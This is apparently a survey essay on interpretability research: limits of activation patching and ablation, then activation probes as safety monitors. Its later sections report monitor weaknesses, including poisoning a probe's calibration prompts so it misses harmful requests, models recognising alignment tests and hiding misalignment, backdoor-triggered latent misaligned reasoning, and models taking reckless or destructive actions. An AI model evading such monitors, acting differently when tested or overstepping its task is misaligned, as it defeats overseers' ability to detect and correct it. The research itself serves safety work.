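An intervention shows how a model behaves after a researcher changes it, but researchers usually want to know how the unchanged model works. Patching a component that the model never uses can change the answer, and a component that the model relies on can appear to do nothing.

### States that the model never produces

Patching often combines numbers from two runs, and the result may be one that no real input produces. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that enough patches of this kind will produce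 activations outside the natural region, unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also measured three common methods, including sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and found that all three moved activations away from the natural distribution.

This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part of the activation. It is a problem if the patch activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give the example of a small network that answers "A" when the sum of three units is positive. One unit computes

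$$\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4).$$

This unit outputs 0 for both natural A inputs, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Suppose a researcher takes the B input (0, 0, 1, 0) and adds the average difference between A and B inputs, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers "A", as the researcher expected. But the whole score of 0.5 comes from this unit, even though it outputs 0 for every natural A input.

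A patch can also seem harmless in one context and change the behaviour in another. In an extended version of the example, the patched network gives the expected answer until a separate context value passes 0.75, and then gives a third answer. The unpatched network gives that third answer only when the value reaches 1.

For methods that learn which directions to swap, Grant and colleagues suggest penalising the distance between a patched activation and natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence from natural activations without making the swaps less successful. They warn that the penalty lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

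Distance from natural activations may not be a good warning sign that an intervention is misleading. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The researchers could switch the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them. In a task of choosing "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the model's own computation.

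Liu and Chen's own test forces each neuron in later layers to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, the test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. It scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when the pathways produced only unusual combinations of ordinary values.

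### Directions that activate a dormant pathway

To isolate one concept, researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that this can create the illusion that the model uses that direction to represent the concept. This happens when the direction combines two components. One differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output, and the other affects the output but normally stays the same.

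Component Q from the pens example could supply the first part. It holds 12 in the three-box problem and 20 in the five-box problem, and nothing reads it. Let a second number, D, be 0 in both problems, and suppose that the score for some answer rises by 1 whenever D rises by 1. Patching Q alone changes nothing. Patching Q and D together also changes nothing, because D is the same in both runs. Now suppose that a researcher patches only the diagonal direction $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the runs is $\Delta = (8, 0)$, and the patch adds the part of it that lies along $d$:

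$$(d \cdot \Delta)\, d = (4, 4).$$

D and the score both rise to 4. The direction appears to encode the number of pens, although neither Q nor D normally helps the model distinguish the two problems.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a feed-forward block, on a task where the model must choose the right name, and also produced the illusion with 100 dimensions at once. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu et al., 2024) disputes their interpretation and how often such cases arise in practice.

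Liu and Chen's results partly support both sides. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by training swaps to produce the intended answer. In the "he" or "she" task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes ran mainly through those pathways. In a grammar task with GPT-2, where the model's own signal was strong, the share was at most 7%. So a learned direction can work through a hidden pathway if one is available and easy to use.

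In unmodified models, however, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's few successes in the grammar task relied on such activity when DAS could not use the one or four most prominent directions. These checks would miss nearly all pathways that keep every neuron within its usual range, so they do not show that hidden pathways are rare.

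A simple safeguard is to patch the whole activation as well, because this requires no training. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show that the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. They cite a published sentiment direction that scored 109.8% on a measure where the whole activation scores 100%. DAS is usually trained to make its effect as large as possible, and most of the excess disappeared when they trained it to match a target effect instead. A learned direction with a larger effect than the whole activation is therefore not better evidence about the model.

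### Compensation by later layers

An ablation can also understate a component's importance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model completes factual statements. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

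Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a network compensates when a single attention head is removed on ordinary text. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. This self-repair was common in later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head even improved the prediction.

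Some of the repair requires no backup component. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, $S$. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so dividing by the new size $S'$ amplifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel, the change in the correct token's score is

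$$\Delta_{\text{score}} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. If the score is 10, the head contributes 0.3 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.306 = −0.106. A 2% change in scale has hidden about two-thirds of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization might explain 30% of self-repair.

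When a component is removed, later components can compensate for it. Researchers can detect this by comparing the component's direct effect in the untouched run with the effect of removing it. They can also freeze later components at their original values. Neither the direct effect nor the removal effect alone measures the component's importance, because a head can contribute to the output in the normal run even if the model could compensate for its removal.

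Compensation may be a side effect of how layers normally interact. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, layers tend to partly reverse what the previous layer added. The reversal grows or shrinks with the previous layer's contribution. If a researcher removes that contribution, the next layer may stop cancelling it, which would make the ablation's effect look smaller.

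### Two causes, either of which is enough

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 take over only when the main heads are missing. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, contrasts such cases with overdetermination, in which two causes act at the same time and either would be enough. Suppose that two components with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ determine the probability that the model starts the pens problem by multiplying:

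$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1 + a_2 - 4)}}.$$

| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Probability of multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 99.999% |
| 0 | 8 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 98.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.8% |

Removing either component alone lowers performance by less than two percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 98. A search that tests components one at a time and ignores changes below five points would miss both.

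Restoring components one at a time would find both, because either one raises the probability from 1.8% to 98.2%. Mueller recommends testing in both directions and using varied prompts, because two components that have the same effect on geography questions may differ on others. Measuring log odds instead of probability can also help. In this example, the log odds are $a_1 + a_2 - 4$, so removing either component lowers them from 12 to 4. Testing every combination is impractical because a million components form about 500 billion pairs.

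It is unclear how often this happens. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had documented backup components in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination. Causes often add up in these models, and when they do, each has a measurable effect.

### The best place to edit

Researchers have also used patching to decide where to edit a model's factual knowledge. Meng and colleagues restored activations to locate factual recall in GPT-2 XL, then used the results to guide edits to its parameters. Mueller cites a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that such results do not accurately identify the best places to edit.

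Restoring an activation shows that it carries enough information to recover the answer on the prompts tested. An edit has to change the answer permanently and across different wordings, without damaging other answers. For example, P holds the 12 in the pens problem, but someone who wanted the model to answer 9 could also change the layer that subtracts. Patching P does not show which edit would work better. Mueller suggests that redundant causes missed by one-at-a-time tests may explain part of the mismatch between patching results and the success of edits.

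The best remedy for misleading answers is to test the edit itself. The test should include paraphrased questions, because Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that some edits fail on them.

### Several explanations can fit

Redundancy also makes it hard to say which circuit produces a behaviour. In the example with two components, a circuit with only the first makes the model multiply 98.2% of the time, and so does a circuit with only the second, so both pass a test of sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues expect this to be usual, so they object to researchers calling a circuit they have found "the" circuit. Grant and colleagues cite evidence, from Méloux and colleagues among others, that circuits and features can be redundant in ways that are hard to enumerate with current methods.

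Researchers have even more choice when they also learn how to translate activations into an algorithm's variables. Liu and Chen cite Sutter and colleagues' 2025 result that a sufficiently flexible translation can match any network to any algorithm.

The pens problem shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model stores the number of boxes $b$, the pens per box $p$ and the number given away $g$, then looks up the answer in a memorised table. It never calculates the total. A researcher translates its activations as

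$$(b, p, g) \rightarrow (bp, b, g).$$

This loses no information, because dividing $bp$ by $b$ recovers $p$. The base problem, with 3 boxes of 4 pens and 2 given away, becomes (12, 3, 2). The source problem, with 5 boxes of 6 pens and 3 given away, becomes (30, 5, 3). Replacing the base problem's first number with the source problem's gives (30, 3, 2), which translates back to 3 boxes of 10 pens with 2 given away. The model looks this up and answers 28.

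The model passes the interchange test because an algorithm that multiplies and then subtracts would also give 28 after the swap. But the multiplication happened in the researcher's translation, and the model only looked up the answer to a different problem.

Restricting the translation to rotations prevents this failure, because a rotation cannot multiply two stored numbers. But Sutter and colleagues, quoted by Tanyel and Ayvaz, observe that even a linear translation sometimes scores higher than the network's own accuracy, possibly because the translation has learned part of the task. Running the same procedure on a network with random parameters, as Heap and colleagues did for feature descriptions, would help show how much the translation contributes.

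### How a long trace makes these problems worse

Most of this evidence concerns the next token. Over a long trace, even a very small effect can make the patched run diverge from the original. If an intervention has a 0.1% chance of altering each token, it has an 86% chance of altering at least one of 2,000 tokens. The final answers may then differ because of an accidental change of wording.

Steering at every token also keeps the model in an artificial state throughout the trace. A few normal-looking sentences are weak evidence that this is harmless, because a hidden pathway may not matter until a later step provides the context for it. Researchers should check the effects at several points in the trace.

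The model also has more opportunities to compensate for an ablation in a reasoning trace. Later layers can respond, and the model can work out a missing result again in the text. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the length of the text affects self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues found that the number of times per token that one layer partly reversed the previous one rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. They measured this in ordinary documents without removing anything, so it is only indirect evidence about ablations in reasoning traces.

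Interventions can also mislead in long chains of causes, because strong links between neighbouring steps do not show that the first step affects the last. Mueller uses the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain and ducks. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. A reasoning trace has the same structure when a mistake prompts a check that leads to the right answer, but the model would have reached that answer without the mistake.

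Keeping only the components that affect the final output can leave out the features that activate those components. In Pythia 70M, a published circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit showed what activated that feature. Mueller measured effects on the feature's activation instead of on the next token, and found earlier features for particular numbers, sequences of numbers and increasing sequences.

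The same component can also serve different purposes at different steps. Suppose P holds 12 while the model counts the pens and 10 while it divides the remaining pens among friends. Setting P to 20 throughout the trace disrupts both calculations. Effects can cancel too. If removing a component at one step raises accuracy by four points and removing it at another lowers accuracy by four, removing it everywhere may appear to have no effect. Researchers can separate these effects by intervening at one step with the text fixed, then letting the model continue and measuring the final answers over many rollouts.

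### Stating what an experiment estimates

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers could avoid many of these misunderstandings by defining their claims more precisely. They ask researchers to specify the estimand (the exact quantity they want to know), the class of interventions the claim covers, and the equivalence class (all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well). The evidence identifies a quantity if every explanation in that class gives it the same value.

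For P, the estimand could be the average change in the probability of answering 18 when P takes its value from a five-box problem. The interventions would be swaps between problems of the same form, so the claim would not cover zero ablation or steering. The equivalence class would include at least two explanations. P might calculate the number of pens, or it might only pass on a number that an earlier component calculated. Both explanations predict the same change, so the experiment identifies the size of the effect but not where the calculation happens. Patching the earlier component while holding P fixed would not distinguish them, because both predict no effect. A researcher would have to find out whether the earlier component already holds 12 or only the 3 and the 4.

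A new kind of intervention can distinguish between explanations that previously looked the same. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to tell apart two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetised.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require identifying only the group of directions that together represent a concept, while editing knowledge requires identifying the individual directions. This could help explain why steering sometimes works where editing fails.

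One objection, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and colleagues (2025), is that researchers should judge a method by whether it works on useful tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over only if the test has ruled out explanations that would succeed there and fail elsewhere. They cite, for example, probes on SAE features that stopped working when the data changed. This reply is convincing when a claim has to hold for new prompts. It matters less if someone only needs an intervention to work on a fixed set of prompts and can test it on all of them.

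Precise definitions do not remove these faults. Later layers will still compensate for an ablated head, but a researcher who defines the estimand as the total effect of removing the head is less likely to mistake the result for the head's contribution in a normal run. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees about individual counterfactuals are very difficult to obtain in practice.

### A five-stage method

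*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes a sequence of checks. Researchers first write down what they expect to find and what would count as evidence. They then extract candidate features, intervene on them, repeat the tests under changed conditions, and measure how well the features work as monitors in a realistic application.

Munigety tried the method on GPT-2 small with the task of choosing the right name. An SAE at layer 9 produced features that were active mainly when a particular name was the correct answer. The table compares some of the ten features tested. The selectivity ratio is a feature's average activation when its name is the correct answer, divided by its average activation when that name is the wrong answer.

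| Feature's name | Selectivity ratio | Drop in logit difference when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

The most selective features often did not have the largest effects, and across all ten features the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. This is a reason not to rank features by selectivity alone, but it is weak evidence of a general negative relationship, because ten unrelated pairs of values would give a correlation at least this far from zero about 9% of the time. The measured effects were also unstable. Removing the Sid feature lowered the logit difference by 0.34 in this experiment but by 0.85 in a later one with the same kind of prompt.

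Removing 15 of the selective features at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts. Munigety attributes this to redundant pathways. Another likely reason is that each feature mainly concerns one name, so only a few of the 15 would matter for any given sentence.

Rewording the prompts left the features strongly active but weakened the effect of removing them. On prompts where a feature's name was correct, the average effect of removing that feature fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the Sid feature, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. Results for the attention head with the largest effect in the original patching experiment were much more stable. Patching it restored 102% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs with the original wording and 96% with the new wording.

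## When is correlational evidence enough?

Some uses of interpretability do not need ablation or patching, which take a lot of computation and can mislead. A company that wants to block requests for help with cyberattacks needs a signal that predicts which requests are harmful, whether or not that signal influences the model's reply. In the pens example, the model never uses component Q, but a monitor could read the number of pens from Q as accurately as from P.

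### What prediction offers

The model already computes its activations, so reading them takes very little extra computation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that saving one layer's activations from a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight. By comparison, testing a single component by intervention can require generating thousands of complete solutions. A probe can also score every token as the model writes it, early enough to stop a response before it is finished.

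Some probes can predict the outcome long before the model reaches it. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes could predict whether the answer would be correct from the first few tokens of a reasoning trace. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) reports that probes on unfinished traces could predict whether the final response would be aligned, though their performance depended on how much of the trace they covered and how far ahead they had to predict.

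A probe for correctness might just detect how hard the problem is. That would undermine any claim about how the model reasons, so the 2025 study of correctness balanced its problems by difficulty. But difficulty is a good enough signal for a program that only has to send likely failures to a stronger model.

A probe can also fail because of its design. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), linear probes performed near chance when predicting the final answer from arbitrary positions in the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. Attention probes, which learn to give some tokens more weight than others, succeeded. The paper's explanation is that no single token is likely to hold the answer consistently throughout a long trace.

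### Probes as monitors

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind drew on their findings to develop the probes it now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds of data, including very long prompts that contain a harmful request among whole code repositories. The table compares two of these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the same requests.

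| Error | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks: short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks: long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
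| Missed attacks: spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks: disguised in a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its score over all the tokens. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up about 0.01% of the tokens in that average. The selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so the length of the prompt no longer dilutes the signal. Kramár and colleagues found and fixed this problem by measuring error rates, without investigating what the activations do inside Gemini.

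The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Neither the probes nor this combination did much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

A second stage is also necessary because attacks are rare. Suppose one short prompt in 10,000 is an attack. In a million prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to monitor its own models, with activation probes as the first layer, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

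### When the threshold stops working

Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. But a monitor raises an alarm when a score passes a fixed threshold. If every score rises by the same amount, harmless prompts cross the threshold even though the AUROC stays the same.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how much this matters when a developer updates the model but keeps the old probe. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and made 18 comparisons across 16 public model updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. If harmless scores followed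 a normal distribution, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would produce that worst-case rise in false alarms.

Setting a new threshold on stored harmless prompts restored the intended rate in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase, without new labels. However, this repair is vulnerable to tampering with the stored prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of the 1,000 stored prompts with harmful ones that the probe scored highly, the new threshold rose so far that the monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Ten replacements were enough because the highest-scoring 1% of the stored set determines the threshold.

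A probe can also have a high AUROC but detect poorly at a particular threshold. Gao tested whether probes could predict that an AI agent was about to follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 cases at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced rates of 19% and 20%. These figures come from one 7-billion-parameter model, and other tasks gave better results. For example, adding activations to text features raised detection of high-stakes requests from 38% to 64% at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%.

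Long tasks make false alarms more likely, because the monitor has more chances to raise one. If each of $n$ independent checks has a false-alarm rate of $p$, the rate for the whole task is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each check has a false-positive rate of $p = 0.05$, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Scores at neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the rate for a reasoning trace would grow more slowly with the number of tokens checked, but a developer still has to set the threshold using whole traces.

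Some changes are harmless. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes tests of 768 probes under different batch sizes and numerical precisions, which slightly alter a model's activations. The probes were robust to this noise when the text stayed the same. But these settings can also change the text that a model generates, which can change the monitor's verdict.

### Pragmatic interpretability

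Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted a similar standard for its research in general. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work directly on problems in AI safety. They measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks chosen because success would be good evidence of progress toward the real goal. They also recommend "method minimalism", which means starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the reasoning trace, and developing new ones only if those fail.

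Nanda and colleagues give their work on sparse autoencoders as one reason for the change. During 2024, they mostly judged the autoencoders by how accurately these reconstructed activations with few active features. They say this taught them little about whether the features were useful. They learned more from a proxy task, which tested their prediction that probes built on a few interpretable features would generalise better to new kinds of data. The prediction turned out to be largely false.

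Pragmatic interpretability can use causal methods as well as correlational ones, and the team's motivating example is an intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests had found a misalignment rate of 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The intervention was useful even without a complete account of how the model recognises a test.

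Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task may not carry over to other settings. They attribute the failure of SAE probes to the training data, which did not determine which features should generalise. If researchers had stated the conditions for identifiability, they could have checked in advance whether the data met them. One condition is that the concepts vary separately. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, researchers cannot tell from that data which of them a feature represents, whatever method they use.

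The Gemini results support parts of both positions. An ordinary attention probe missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% in long ones, so its performance on short prompts was a poor predictor of its performance on long ones. But a better proxy task, with long prompts, exposed the failure without any theory of identifiability. The objection is strongest when researchers cannot reproduce the new conditions in advance, because a test covers only the changes that someone thought to include. The theory is also hard to apply in those cases, because someone still has to show that its assumptions hold in a large model after deployment.

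### Unwritten reasoning and root causes

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its interpretability team used to concentrate on decomposing models into components and describing how they interact, but now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). Two of its main aims are to monitor misalignment that models do not put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

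The first aim has become more urgent because written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Correlational evidence can be enough for a monitor that detects misaligned reasoning a model doesn't write down, but developers need labeled examples to train and test the monitor, and there is no written reasoning to label. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) addressed this by using a model that reasons in continuous hidden states and a trigger that researchers could insert to prepare it for misaligned reasoning. A probe on the first of six latent steps missed 113 of 1,000 triggered cases, and a probe on the last step missed 437, while false alarms stayed between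 8% and 10%. A monitor that checked only the last step would therefore have missed many cases, apparently because triggered and ordinary reasoning had become more alike by then.

Another approach needs no labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test when its output did not mention one. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that a description is true, so the researchers checked these cases with independent methods. This is a good use of correlational evidence because it gave them a hypothesis to test.

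The second aim, finding root causes, requires causal evidence. Lindsey writes that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision. A probe can help identify the thought, but only an intervention can show whether the thought or the context affected the decision.

### Matching the evidence to the use

The evidence that researchers need depends on what they want to do with a result.

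| Use | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Is the model doing this, or about to? | Error rates at the chosen threshold, on data like those the monitor will receive |
| Explaining | Did this component contribute to the behaviour? | Interventions on the component, with checks for compensation and unnatural states |
| Changing | Will this edit produce the behaviour we want? | Tests of the edit itself, including its side effects |
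| Forecasting | What will the model do under new conditions? | Tests under varied conditions, or causal evidence about what the behaviour depends on |

Detection requires the least knowledge of the model. Joshi and colleagues note that a yes-or-no classifier only requires identifying the representation up to an affine transformation, such as a rotation, stretch or shift, because a linear probe can still separate the two classes after any of these. This is why the Gemini monitor works even though nobody has established which of the monitor's directions, if any, Gemini uses.

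Explaining a model's behavior can require more than correlational evidence. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive. That awareness might contribute to the action, restrain it or have no effect. Researchers could test this by suppressing the relevant activations and measuring how often the model still acts. Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Mythos Preview separates monitoring from explanation, with one section on large-scale monitoring of activations and another on the representations that mediate destructive actions. If the root cause lies in training, intervening on activations will not find it, and researchers would have to compare models trained with and without the suspected data.

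A probe that predicts a model's behavior well does not necessarily show how to change it. *ChainSearch* (2026) reports that linear probes could predict from a model's activations whether its final answer would be correct, but warns that the probe's direction may not be the best one for steering. The researchers therefore also trained vectors directly to make a valid answer more likely. A vector can do this without explaining anything about reasoning, as did the one that mainly made a model begin with "To".

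Forecasting is harder because a correlation can disappear when conditions change. Causal evidence may help even if the forecast makes no causal claim. After an update, component P would probably still hold the number of pens in some form, because the model needs it for the answer. Nothing in training would preserve the copy in Q, so a monitor that reads Q could fail without warning.

Experiments can also fail to reproduce the relevant conditions. After several of its models took harmful actions in real cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic recreated the incidents in simulated environments. The models again took harmful actions, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. An intervention in the simulation could show what causes the behaviour there, but a model that believes its actions are real might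 behave differently for reasons absent from the simulation.
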